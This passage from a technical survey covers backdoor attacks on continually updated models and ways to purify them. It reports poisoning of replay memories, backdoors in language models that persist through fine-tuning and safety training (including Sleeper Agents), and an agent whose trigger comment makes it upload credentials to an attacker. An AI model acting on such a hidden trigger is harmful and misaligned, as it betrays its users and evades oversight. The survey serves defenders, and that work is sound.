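Researchers have directly measured a more obvious danger, a replay memory that contains triggered examples. Ariffin and colleagues assumed an attacker who could write to an intrusion detector's replay memory but had no access to its weights. The attacker gave some stored traffic records an unusual timing pattern and labelled them harmless. After the updates, the detector let through 95% to 100% of attacks with that pattern, while its overall accuracy stayed above 97%. When the attacker instead gave every stored record a wrong label, accuracy fell to 0.53%, which any operator would notice.

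The experiment used one dataset and one random seed, so the exact rates may not carry over to other systems. The owner of this detector could not just stop using replay, because accuracy after the four rounds was 3.24% with EWC and 6.99% with LwF, the alternatives, compared with 99.49% with a replay memory holding 1% of each class's training records. Ariffin and colleagues conclude that the integrity of the memory is a strict operational requirement.

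A poisoned record in the replay memory can return in every later update, whereas a poisoned batch of ordinary data influences only one. *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (2026) argues that the effect is stronger in contrastive learning, which trains a model to place related inputs close together in feature space. Each replay then shapes the features as well as the label.

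*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested several replay methods against an attacker who poisoned 5% of the data in every task. All the methods started from the same pretrained vision transformer, and the replay methods could store 500 examples. The table shows the success rates of the BadNets attack after the last task.

| Replay method | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Tiny ImageNet, 20 tasks |
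|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM | 14.23% | 44.91% | 46.52% |
| GEM, the method A-GEM simplifies | 47.22% | 2.45% | 2.93% |
| DER++, which also stores old model outputs | 33.59% | 40.66% | 22.11% |

The ranking of replay methods changes completely between datasets, and each figure comes from a single training run, so the table is no basis for choosing one. It also doesn't show how long an old backdoor lasts, because every task included new poisoned data.

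Lin and colleagues propose filtering each task's data before training. A frozen pretrained network turns the images into feature vectors, and the method splits each class into two clusters. If the split looks natural, the method keeps the whole class. Otherwise, it treats the more compact cluster as suspicious, because a shared trigger should make images more alike. It later relabels and reuses some of the suspicious images. Each task also gets its own small module, which the method freezes when the task ends.

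Attack success was at most 1.20% across three attacks and three datasets. In a test on CIFAR-100 with three random seeds, BadNets had a 27.54% success rate when modules were frozen without the filter, and 0.08% with the full method. The filter evidently provides most of the protection, and freezing alone does not keep a backdoor out. If the owner freezes a module that already contains a backdoor, later updates cannot remove the backdoor.

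These results may be optimistic because the method trained for six epochs per task, while the methods it was compared with trained for one, and because the attacks were not designed to hide the cluster of poisoned images. The filter also relies on the pretrained network being clean. Even so, stopping poisoned examples before they reach the model or its memory is safer than relying on later updates to erase them.

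### Language models under repeated fine-tuning

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who adapts a downloaded language model several times. The backdoor made the model refuse to answer when a trigger appeared in SST-2, a movie-review task. The user first fine-tuned the model on clean SST-2 data, as a defender might, and then on programming and mathematics problems mixed with clean SST-2 examples to preserve its skill at the movie-review task.

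In their summary, the researchers report a 50% to 70% loss of effectiveness for representative backdoors over several rounds, but their detailed results vary much more, as the table shows. Each cell gives attack success at release, after the clean SST-2 round, and after the round on other tasks.

| Backdoor | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | LLaMA3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare words | 100% → 70% → below 30% | 46% → 0% → 0% | 87% → 4% → 2% |
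| Trigger chosen for a strong initial attack | 100% → 91% → 15% | 100% → 4% → 17% | 100% → 77% → 29% |
| Direct edit of the weights | 69% → 48% → 51% | 53% → 54% → 52% | 49% → 53% → 55% |
| Backdoor designed to persist | 100% → 100% → 99% | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

The backdoor made by editing weights was weak from the start but barely faded in the two larger models. A user who had seen only the rare-word backdoor disappear would have overestimated how well updates remove backdoors. All three models are small by current standards, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, and the results may differ for larger ones.

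Cui and colleagues explain the differences by gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the clean task and the backdoor. The higher the similarity, the more a training step that improves the clean task also maintains the backdoor. On SST-2, clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate of a backdoor with a similarity of 0.20 from 100% to 70%, while a backdoor with a similarity of 0.60 stayed at 100%.

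The researchers describe the backdoor at 0.20 as being in conflict with clean training, but a positive cosine does not mean conflict, as the earlier calculation for angles below 90° showed. Their own theory offers a better explanation. With some constants combined, it states that an update of size $\Delta$ that does not raise the clean loss leaves the backdoor loss at no more than

$$L_b^{\text{before}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - k\,\Delta\cos\varphi,$$

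where $\cos\varphi$ is the gradient similarity and $\beta$ and $k$ are positive constants. The bound rules out any weakening as long as

$$\Delta < \frac{2k\cos\varphi}{\beta}.$$

Raising the similarity from 0.20 to 0.60 therefore triples the distance the weights can move before the bound allows the backdoor to weaken, which gives defenders another reason to make larger changes to the weights. This is only a rough guide, because the researchers computed the similarity from gradients at the last layer, not from those of all the weights. The comparison also covers only two backdoors, and gradient similarity may not explain why the weight-edited backdoor persisted.

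A defender cannot measure the similarity without the trigger and the attacker's intended output, since both are needed to compute the backdoor's gradient. A defender could use a reconstructed trigger, but the measurement would be only as accurate as the reconstruction. Clean accuracy is not a substitute for the similarity. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model's clean accuracy was 91.06% with the backdoor whose success rate had fallen to 70% and 92.88% with the backdoor that still worked every time.

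The clearest evidence that preserving a model's knowledge can also preserve a backdoor comes from a further test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a backdoor designed to persist. When the user trained on programming and mathematics without any SST-2 examples, attack success fell to 67% and SST-2 accuracy fell to 80.83%. When the user also replayed clean SST-2 examples, SST-2 accuracy was 87.79% and attack success was 100%. Freezing part of the model gave 94.95% SST-2 accuracy and 100% attack success, but cut accuracy on the programming task from 45.80% to 9.80%. The replayed examples contained no trigger, so in this case even clean data helped preserve the backdoor.

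Attackers can design backdoors to outlast updates, as Guo and colleagues, Pham and colleagues, and Cui and colleagues have shown. Some backdoors become active only after fine-tuning. In *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), attack success in image-classification tests was below 1% before the user's clean fine-tuning and above 99% afterwards. An owner therefore can't rely on a clean test result from before an update, or assume that the update will weaken a backdoor.

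### A maintenance routine

No one has tested a complete routine for models that keep changing, but these experiments support the following order of work:

1. Test the model as delivered and keep an unaltered copy.
2. Purify it before the first update, with all protection against forgetting switched off.
3. Rebuild whatever the continual learning method uses to represent the old model.
4. Check each new batch of data before the model trains on it or any of it enters the replay memory.
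5. Update the model, if possible with a learning rate that rises to a high peak and then falls.
6. Test the exact version that will go into use.

Protection against forgetting has to be off during purification because the two have opposite aims. SEAM, for example, deliberately makes the model forget, and an EWC penalty would resist that. The third step prevents the same conflict in later updates. If EWC still uses the backdoored weights as its reference, the next update pulls the purified model back towards them, so the owner should recompute the reference weights and importance values from the purified model and clean data. LwF's recorded predictions, DGR's generator and any stored outputs of the old model also need replacing.

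The owner should treat a replay memory as suspect if it came with the model or drew on outside data. It is safest to empty the memory and refill it from trusted sources. If that is impossible, the owner can filter it class by class and keep only examples with a known origin. In tests by Sha and colleagues, a 1% share of poisoned examples was enough to restore backdoors quickly. That is only five examples in a memory of 500, though their share of an actual update may be smaller, depending on how heavily the method replays old examples.

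Few people should have write access to the memory, and a log should record when each example was added and where it came from. Stored checksums can reveal later changes to an example or its label, but not poison that was there from the start. If poisoned examples turn up, deleting them is not enough, because the model has already trained on them. The owner can restore a version of the model from before those examples arrived, or purify the current one and rebuild the memory.

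Testing a model before its first update is useful because some detectors work best while a backdoor is strong. In 2022, Li and colleagues tried to adapt the detector Neural Cleanse to fading backdoors by requiring the trigger patch it reconstructs to work on only 50% of inputs. This raised the average anomaly score of clean models to 2.27, above the usual alarm threshold of 2, so the detector could no longer separate clean models from backdoored ones. Testing after the update is still necessary, because the update may have activated a dormant backdoor.

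The owner should test the model after every update that changes the weights, including one that only adds or merges an adapter. Small updates can add up, so it also helps to compare the current version with the last purified version, not just the previous one.

**Repeating the purification.** Purifying after every update would take a lot of compute and could gradually reduce accuracy. FT-SAM lowered accuracy by about half a point on average in the CIFAR-10 comparison, so twelve monthly rounds could lower it by six points if the losses accumulated. It makes more sense to purify again when a test suggests a backdoor, when a data source turns out to be compromised, or when the owner replaces the base model. It also makes sense just before the owner permanently freezes a module, since later updates will no longer change it.

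## Language models

A language model writes text instead of choosing a label, so an attacker has many more outputs to aim for. A trigger can make the model switch from English to German, write gibberish, comply with a dangerous request or run a command that sends passwords to a stranger. Language models also go through several stages of training. In pretraining, they learn to predict text from a large collection of web pages. Developers then fine-tune them on example conversations or tasks, and often add reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers or completed tasks. A backdoor planted early is useful to the attacker only if it survives all the later training, which could remove it even if no developer suspects it is there.

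### Measuring attack success in open-ended text

Open-ended text has no target class, so each behaviour needs its own definition of the attack success rate (ASR). Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors for three behaviours and measured each one differently. For gibberish, they compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model:

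$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the text. An average rise of more than 50 counted as a working backdoor. For a switch from English to German, they counted the triggered texts that changed language. For compliance with harmful requests, they had another model, GPT-4o, judge each answer.

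Some behaviours can't be measured until late in training. For example, a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests has no visible effect until the model has learned to refuse them, because before safety training the model continues harmful text as readily as any other text.

The fair comparison is still with a clean model, whose score depends on the behaviour. A clean model almost never switches to German halfway through an English text, but it often writes something cheerful. An ASR of 30% would therefore be alarming for a language switch, but for a backdoor that makes the text more positive, it might be no higher than a clean model's score.

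Souly and colleagues also measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs containing a phrase similar to the trigger, but not the trigger itself, for which the model behaves normally. When this accuracy is low, phrases close to the trigger also set off the backdoor, so a defender who is guessing has more chances to set it off.

### Clean pretraining and clean fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues tested how much poison an attacker needs by pretraining 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on text containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A buyer therefore can't assume that a huge training set has made the poison too dilute to work. In image classifiers, backdoors planted at low poisoning rates were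 often the hardest to remove by fine-tuning, but these experiments did not test whether the same holds for language models.

The test of clean pretraining used Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions. The researchers planted the German-switching backdoor in a version from halfway through pretraining, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell only slowly, although even the shortest run used about 3.6 billion tokens of clean text, at about 2.1 million tokens per step.

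How fast the attack success rate (ASR) fell during clean training depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples within a batch and how often a poisoned batch appeared, then compared three backdoors that all had an ASR of almost 100% before clean training. The ASR of one backdoor fell faster than that of another at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, the researchers draw no conclusion about which mixture lasts longest. But neither the ASR before clean training nor the early rate of decline predicts how much of a backdoor will remain.

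In a related run, they planted the backdoor 1,000 steps before the end of pretraining, using five entirely poisoned batches. The ASR then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it dropped about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Near-trigger accuracy recovered quickly, which means that training on clean text made the backdoor more precise, and so harder to find by accident, long before removing it.

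Fine-tuning on clean examples worked better in another experiment by Souly and colleagues. They planted a backdoor for harmful compliance in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and then fine-tuned the model on harmless instructions. However many poisoned examples the model had seen, the attack success rate was close to zero after 100,000 clean examples, but few defenders have that many vetted examples. At the batch size of 32, 100,000 examples is about 3,100 updates, although Souly and colleagues report 32,000.

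### Safety training

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave well in general, does not always remove backdoors. The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor, one of which made it insert vulnerabilities into code. According to the summary by Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers worked best, especially for smaller models. The code backdoor also stayed active under reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

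Later results are mixed. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested backdoors planted during pretraining in models of up to 7 billion parameters. A backdoor that made models output gibberish survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, but backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests mostly did not.

Souly and colleagues got a more encouraging result with simulated safety training. They treated answering in German as the bad behaviour and trained backdoored models on German questions without the trigger, paired with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which they could train only through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface, 100 such examples brought the ASR below 30%, though not to zero. For Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero.

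Safety training may work best on backdoors whose output it directly discourages. The simulated training taught the models not to answer in German, and ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary safety training has no examples that correct gibberish, because the model writes gibberish only when it sees the trigger. No experiment here has isolated this explanation, and model size could also explain the results, since *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors persisted more in larger models. Still, the explanation suggests that a defender who doesn't know the trigger but can guess what the attacker wants could train the model against that behavior.

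### Training agents

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to carry out tasks. Developers often build one from somebody else's model, using supervised fine-tuning on successful examples and then reinforcement learning on tasks. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) followed a backdoor through both stages in three programming models from the Qwen family. The trigger was a short comment in a code file. When the agent read the comment, it issued a command that uploaded a file of credentials to the attacker's server.

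Fine-tuning used 5,000 clean task records and 3,000 updates, and reinforcement learning ran for 150 steps. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 triggered test cases.

| Model | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

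Fine-tuning produced nearly all of the effect. Reinforcement learning changed the outcome of at most 1% of test cases overall. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, the largest model's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 6% to 12% after reinforcement learning, but with so few test cases, the rise could be due to chance. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports the same pattern for agents that browse websites or serve customers. Their task performance improved after reinforcement learning, but the ASR barely changed.

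The method of reinforcement learning explains why it has so little effect. The model makes several attempts $o_1,\dots,o_k$ at a task $x$, and each attempt gets a score $A_i$ for how much better or worse it did than the group's average. Leaving out some refinements, training then follows the gradient

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to an attempt. Only behaviour that occurs in an attempt can get a bad score. The tasks contain no trigger, and without it the backdoored models never issued the malicious command in 100 test cases, so training has nothing to penalise. The learning rate was also a hundred times lower than in fine-tuning, which makes accidental forgetting less likely.

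In all three models, the gradient of the clean loss partly opposed that of the backdoor loss, so a small fine-tuning step on clean data weakened the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in the image attacks they measured. The opposing gradients may be one reason clean fine-tuning worked fairly well on these language models.

After another 3,100 updates on the original records, the 7-billion-parameter model's attack success rate (ASR) was still 17%. A further 3,100 updates on new records lowered the ASR to 2%, while a shorter continuation on the original records left it at 16%. The new records were failed attempts at tasks, so novelty may not be the only reason for the difference. Zhan and colleagues did not establish whether the model stayed as capable.

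These figures may be too optimistic for other backdoors. In an earlier version of the experiment, which divided the data differently, the ASR after fine-tuning was 40% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The largest model is also unusual because planting the backdoor cut its success rate on a standard set of programming tasks from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that a buyer would have noticed by comparing it with the original model.

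A low ASR is less reassuring for an agent than for a classifier because an attacker can put the trigger in many files. If each of 20 encounters had an independent 7% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

$$1 - 0.93^{20} \approx 77\%.$$

Real encounters are not independent, but one successful upload is enough to lose the credentials.

### Purifying a model before anyone adapts it

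Some attacks target every future use of a general model. The attacker trains the model to turn any text containing the trigger into one fixed vector, much as BadEncoder does with images. Whoever later fine-tunes the model adds a classifier head, which assigns that vector a label. The attacker doesn't know in advance which label, but can try a few triggers and see which label each one produces.

A platform that distributes models could remove such a backdoor once, before anyone downloads the model, but it doesn't know what the downloaders' tasks will be. Zhu, Cui and colleagues proposed a method for this situation in *Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models by Regularized Continual Pre-training* (2023). The method, RECIPE, continues pretraining on a small amount of clean, unlabelled text and adds a penalty on the size of the weights:

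$$L = \sum_{i\in A}\lVert W_i\rVert + L_{\text{PT}},$$

where $W_i$ holds the weights of layer $i$, $A$ is the set of layers to be penalised, and $L_{\text{PT}}$ is the ordinary pretraining loss. The derivative of $\lVert W_i\rVert$ is $W_i/\lVert W_i\rVert$, so a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$W_i \leftarrow \Big(1-\frac{\eta}{\lVert W_i\rVert}\Big)W_i - \eta\,\nabla_{W_i} L_{\text{PT}}.$$

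The penalty shrinks every weight in the layer by the same fraction. The pretraining loss pushes a weight back up if the model needs it for ordinary text, but a weight used only for triggered text keeps shrinking. RECIPE in effect applies a much stronger version of the weight decay in the toy model.

Observations of BERT, a text encoder from Google, fit this idea. Adding a trigger word to a text left mostly the same neurons active in a clean BERT, but the overlap was low in a backdoored one, so some of its neurons responded specifically to the trigger. After RECIPE, the overlap rose. RECIPE also reduced the average attack success rate on three classification tasks from 99.88% to 8.10% for NeuBA, an attack that uses rare mathematical symbols as triggers. It needed less than 0.001% as much text as the original pretraining.

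*Patronus*, by Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), instead tries to find the triggers and then trains the model to ignore them. The search relies on how triggered texts cluster. In a backdoored BERT, a text and its triggered version had almost unrelated vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.08, compared with 0.97 in a clean BERT. Different texts with the same trigger were nearly identical, at 0.99. The method works as follows:

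1. Insert several candidate words into clean texts and compute the vectors.
2. Score the candidates by how tightly texts with the same candidate cluster, and how far the clusters lie from clean texts and from each other.
3. Use the gradient of this score to estimate which other words would do better, replace the candidates, and repeat.
4. Keep a candidate as a suspected trigger if its texts have a similarity below 0.4 to the clean versions and above 0.9 to each other.
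5. Train the model on texts with and without the suspected triggers.

For a general model, the training in the last step makes the vector $M(x\oplus t)$ of a text with a suspected trigger match that of the plain text. It also keeps the vectors of plain texts close to those of a frozen copy $M_0$ of the suspect model:

$$\lVert M(x\oplus t)-M(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert M(x)-M_0(x)\rVert^2.$$

Someone who already knows the task can instead fine-tune on labelled examples and on copies of them that contain the suspected triggers but keep the correct labels.

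The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of a backdoor called POR in a BERT model after fine-tuning on each task. The last column is the average over all nine tasks that Zhao and colleagues tested.

| Treatment | Movie reviews | Offensive posts | Spam | Nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task fine-tuning only | 99.55% | 100% | 35.37% | 91.0% |
| Pruning | 59.94% | 98.68% | 15.45% | 45.6% |
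| RECIPE | 18.17% | 54.51% | 6.94% | 21.1% |
| Patronus, general model | 8.96% | 45.56% | 1.44% | 13.4% |
| Patronus, during task fine-tuning | 10.16% | 31.11% | 1.03% | 11.0% |
| Clean model, no backdoor | 8.02% | 30.90% | 0.39% | 11.5% |

Ordinary task fine-tuning left most of the POR backdoor in place but weakened other backdoors more. NeuBA's average attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning was about 45%. A clean model already misclassifies many of the triggered offensive posts (bottom row), so an ASR of 31% on that task doesn't indicate a remaining backdoor, whereas RECIPE's 55% does.

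With the task version of Patronus, texts with a trigger still formed separate clusters, so the model still distinguished them from plain texts even though its labels were correct. With the general version, triggered and plain texts mixed completely. The general version may therefore be safer if the model will be trained further, despite its slightly higher ASR.

Patronus raised no false alarms on 15 clean models. It found nearly all single-token triggers but only 77% to 86% of those that were longer words. The full search took about 25 minutes to an hour per model. However, Patronus can find only triggers that consist of words, and nearly all the tests used encoders much smaller than current chat models. The largest model tested was GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion weights, and it also only classified text. These tests did not show that either Patronus or RECIPE can remove a backdoor that changes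 what a model writes.

### Unlearning a known trigger to remove an unknown one

If the defender knows the trigger, a little training on text that contains it but continues normally usually removes the backdoor. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) asked in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* whether removing a known backdoor this way also removes others. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models with 1 to 8 billion weights, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. The backdoors made the model switch to French or German, adopt a positive or negative tone, write only in capitals or only in lower case, or say its name was Bob or Alice. Each trigger was three unusual words.

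The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time with 20 training steps on data in which only 1% of the texts contained the trigger. In a control run of the same length, no texts contained the trigger, and the attack success rate of every backdoor stayed the same. The control run used about 84 million tokens of clean text, far more than most small teams have, but made only 20 updates. The experiments in which clean fine-tuning worked made about 3,000 updates, which suggests that the number of updates matters more than the amount of text.

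Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German trigger also disabled the French one, as did unlearning the trigger for either upper or lower case. The Bob and Alice backdoors stayed close to full strength when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. Bouger and colleagues suspect that a fixed sentence relies on a more robust mechanism than a change of style does.

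To explain the pattern, they measured how much each removal changed the activity of every part of the network on texts with a given trigger. Let $d_i^{(\ell)}$ be the average change in part $\ell$ after removal $i$. The distance between two removals is then

$$\sum_\ell \big|d_i^{(\ell)} - d_j^{(\ell)}\big|.$$

Removing one backdoor usually disabled a second one when the effect on the network was close enough, by this measure, to that of removing the second one directly. The rank correlation between distance and ASR was about 0.9 for the Qwen and Llama models and 0.7 for Gaperon. Some of this correlation is to be expected whatever the cause, because once a trigger stops working, the network's activity on triggered text will resemble that of a model whose backdoor was removed on purpose. A defender also can't use the distance directly, since computing it requires knowing the hidden trigger.

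Bouger and colleagues propose that defenders plant their own backdoors and then remove them, hoping that this also removes an attacker's backdoor. The closest test of this used Gaperon, a model whose developers had deliberately planted French and German backdoors during pretraining. The researchers later added a lower-case backdoor, and removing it also weakened the two older ones. This is promising because the older backdoors came from a different stage of training.

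The main doubt is that the triggers in the main tests all had the same form, so the models may simply have learned to ignore three odd words in a row. When the researchers used ten owl emojis as the trigger for positive text, unlearning the French trigger had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although unlearning the emoji trigger did weaken the French one. These two backdoors influenced each other only weakly to begin with, so the test doesn't show whether the form of the trigger matters. A defender who tries the method should plant triggers of several forms, including symbols, whole sentences and changes of style.

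Removing the backdoors does little harm to a model's general performance. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B stayed within half a point of its score before removal. Planting the backdoors can do more harm, because it requires further training on a narrower set of texts. Qwen3-8B dropped from 74.7 to 70.0 at that stage, and removal did not restore the lost points.

### Adapters and full tuning

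Many teams don't have enough memory to train all the weights of a large model and use an adapter instead. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, the adapter has about 131,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W$.

Full tuning may not remove more of a backdoor than training an adapter does. Take one layer with fixed inputs, and suppose that the trigger adds a direction $t$ at right angles to every clean input $x$. Under plain gradient descent, full tuning changes the layer's weights $W$ by a sum of terms $\delta x^{\top}$, where $\delta$ is the error signal for that input. Since $x^{\top}t = 0$, the layer's response to the trigger does not change. In an adapter $BA$, theمatrix $A$ usually starts at random values $A_0$, and $A_0t$ is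 not zero. After training, the adapter adds $BA_0t$ to the layer's response, which disturbs the backdoor slightly and at random. Neither method targets the trigger, and in a real network, where directions overlap and inputs change, the size of the updates probably matters more.

Results are mixed on whether fine-tuning only some of a model's weights weakens a backdoor. In Cui and colleagues' tests of repeated fine-tuning, freezing part of the model preserved a persistent backdoor completely. Souly and colleagues suspect that their backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo was easy to weaken because OpenAI's interface trains only an adapter, so the backdoor sat in relatively few weights. Training an adapter may be enough to remove a backdoor that another adapter introduced, but a backdoor from pretraining can be spread across the whole network.

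Teams with enough memory to tune all the weights should therefore do so. Otherwise, they should use adapters on every layer and merge them into the model before testing.

### What a small team can expect

If a team has downloaded an open-weight model and has 3,000 clean examples of its own task, plain fine-tuning will probably weaken a backdoor but can't be relied on to remove it. In the agent experiments, fine-tuning on 5,000 examples left an attack success rate between 7% and 49%, depending on the model and the data. With the Llama chat model, it took 100,000 examples to bring the rate close to zero.

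The team can still improve its chances of removing the backdoor by using small batches and making several passes, which give more updates from the same data. With batches of eight, five passes over 3,000 examples come to 1,875 updates, whereas batches of 256 would give about 60. After several passes, new examples may help more than repeating the old ones.

A few hundred examples should target the outputs that would do the most damage. If the team fears that the model will comply with harmful requests, the team can include a variety of such requests paired with refusals. For an agent, the team can include situations in which the agent might send files elsewhere, paired with the correct action. These examples don't need to contain the trigger, and about a hundred of them had a large effect in the German test. They can't help against behaviour the team didn't anticipate.

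Narrow fine-tuning can also lower a model's scores on other tasks. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 50%. Part of the drop was due to formatting, because the model had stopped replying with just a letter. A team fine-tuning on a narrow task should mix in general instructions from a trusted source and test skills outside that task.

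If the downloaded model is someone's modified version of a well-known one, starting again from the original publisher's copy is simpler than trying to remove a backdoor. The team can then do its own fine-tuning and avoid whatever that person may have added. If the modifications are too valuable to give up, a clean copy of the base model also makes it possible to use a method such as ProtoPurify.

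## Checking that the backdoor is gone

The owner of a suspect model can't measure the attack success rate (ASR) without the trigger, and published figures only show how well a method worked on other models. Substitutes for the ASR are better at detecting that purification failed than at confirming that it worked.

### Testing with a reconstructed trigger

Search methods such as Neural Cleanse produce a pattern that pushes many images into one class. The defender can add this pattern to held-out images and count how many change class, first with the suspect model and then with the purified one. If many still change class with the purified model, the purification has probably failed.

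A low count is harder to interpret, because the pattern may share only some features with the attacker's trigger. In 2024, Min and colleagues purified CIFAR-10 models with BTI-DBF, which reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to resist it. The real triggers then succeeded only about 1.5% of the time, but a little retraining restored the backdoors. Models tuned on the real triggers with correct labels resisted this retraining much better. The researchers conclude that current methods can't recover all of a backdoor's features.

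Testing the model on a trigger pattern found by search is circular if the defender already used that pattern for purification. Passing then shows only that the model learned its training examples. Searching again with a different method and different images is a better test. Searches also find patterns that fool models without any backdoor, so it helps to run the same search on a trusted model of the same kind for comparison.

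### Planting a probe

A defender can also plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, fine-tune the model on clean data, and test whether that trigger still works. If it doesn't, the defender hopes the unknown backdoor is gone too.

Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, found a case where it did not. They studied retrievers, which pick the documents that a language model reads before answering a question. One of their backdoors made the retriever favour irrelevant documents when the question contained the word "author", which made the answers worse. They scored answers by F1, which measures how well an answer's words match those of the correct answer.

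They first tried ordinary defences. They fine-tuned the retriever on 27,500 clean examples for 5 to 30 epochs, compared with the two epochs it took to plant the backdoor. In a separate test, they removed the smallest 30% of the weights in its linear layers before fine-tuning. The table shows F1 on two sets of questions, using for each defence the number of epochs that gave the best result on triggered questions.

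| Treatment | HotpotQA, clean | HotpotQA, triggered | TriviaQA, clean | TriviaQA, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.99 | 25.62 | 72.35 | 46.71 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 55.51 | 25.46 | 70.62 | 47.50 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 54.16 | 25.52 | 71.74 | 47.64 |

Even at its best, clean fine-tuning left a gap of 30 points on HotpotQA and 23 on TriviaQA. On 90 HotpotQA questions that naturally contain the word "author", the original retriever gave an F1 of 56.43 and the backdoored one 21.71, so the word doesn't cause the gap by itself.

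The researchers then planted a probe in a backdoored retriever whose triggered F1 on HotpotQA was 28.07. The probe made the retriever prefer one document, and it worked on all 512 training examples. After they trained the probe away, it worked on none of them. The original backdoor remained, with a triggered F1 of 25.99, so a defender who measured only the probe would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone.

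In this test, the researchers used the probe's trigger to remove it, which a defender can't do with an unknown backdoor. A fairer test is to plant the probe in a copy of the suspect model and purify the copy with the exact method and settings intended for the original, without using the probe's trigger. If the probe survives, the purification is too weak. If it disappears, the purification can remove backdoors like the probe, but the defender doesn't know how similar the attacker's backdoor is. In the language models of Bouger and colleagues, removing one backdoor often disabled similar ones but left others almost intact.

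A defender therefore learns more from several probes with different kinds of trigger than from a single probe. The number of test inputs also matters, because if the attack fails on all $n$ triggered inputs, its true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, or about 1% with 300 inputs.

### Measuring how far the weights moved

The simplest check needs no trigger. With $\theta_B$ for the suspect model's weights and $\theta$ for those after purification, the relative distance is

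$$\frac{\lVert \theta - \theta_B \rVert}{\lVert \theta_B \rVert}.$$

After plain fine-tuning, a distance near zero suggests that the run hardly changed the model. It is best to compute the distance for each layer, because the overall distance can be large even if one layer was frozen.

A large change in the weights is little evidence that the backdoor is gone. The toy model with a shared weight had the score $v(as+bt)$, with $v=1$, $a=2$ and $b=6$. Doubling $v$ and halving $a$ and $b$ moves the weight vector by about half its original length but leaves every output the same, including those on triggered inputs. Something similar can happen in a real network. Zhang and colleagues' BadNets backdoor was still at full strength after 100 epochs of clean training.

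### A low attack success rate is not removal

Even a defender who knew the trigger and measured an ASR near zero could not be sure the backdoor was completely gone. Min and colleagues tested for remnants of the backdoor with a retuning attack, in which they briefly trained a purified model on a small dataset that included a few triggered images with the attacker's label. If the purified model learns the backdoor much faster than a clean model does, some of the old backdoor must have remained.

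For CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 images and five epochs. Only one of the images had a trigger in the Blended test, two in the label-consistent test, five in the BadNets test and ten in the SSBA test. They kept these numbers low because ten BadNets images would have raised the ASR of a clean model considerably. The table shows the ASR before and after retuning for a ResNet-18 at a poisoning rate of 5%. ANP (adversarial neuron pruning) removes neurons that seem abnormally sensitive.

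| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.57% → 0.20% | 0.90% → 8.12% | 0.61% → 1.26% | 0.81% → 1.33% |
| Tuned on the true trigger | 0.94% → 1.08% | 3.37% → 4.93% | 0.53% → 2.47% | 0.52% → 0.41% |
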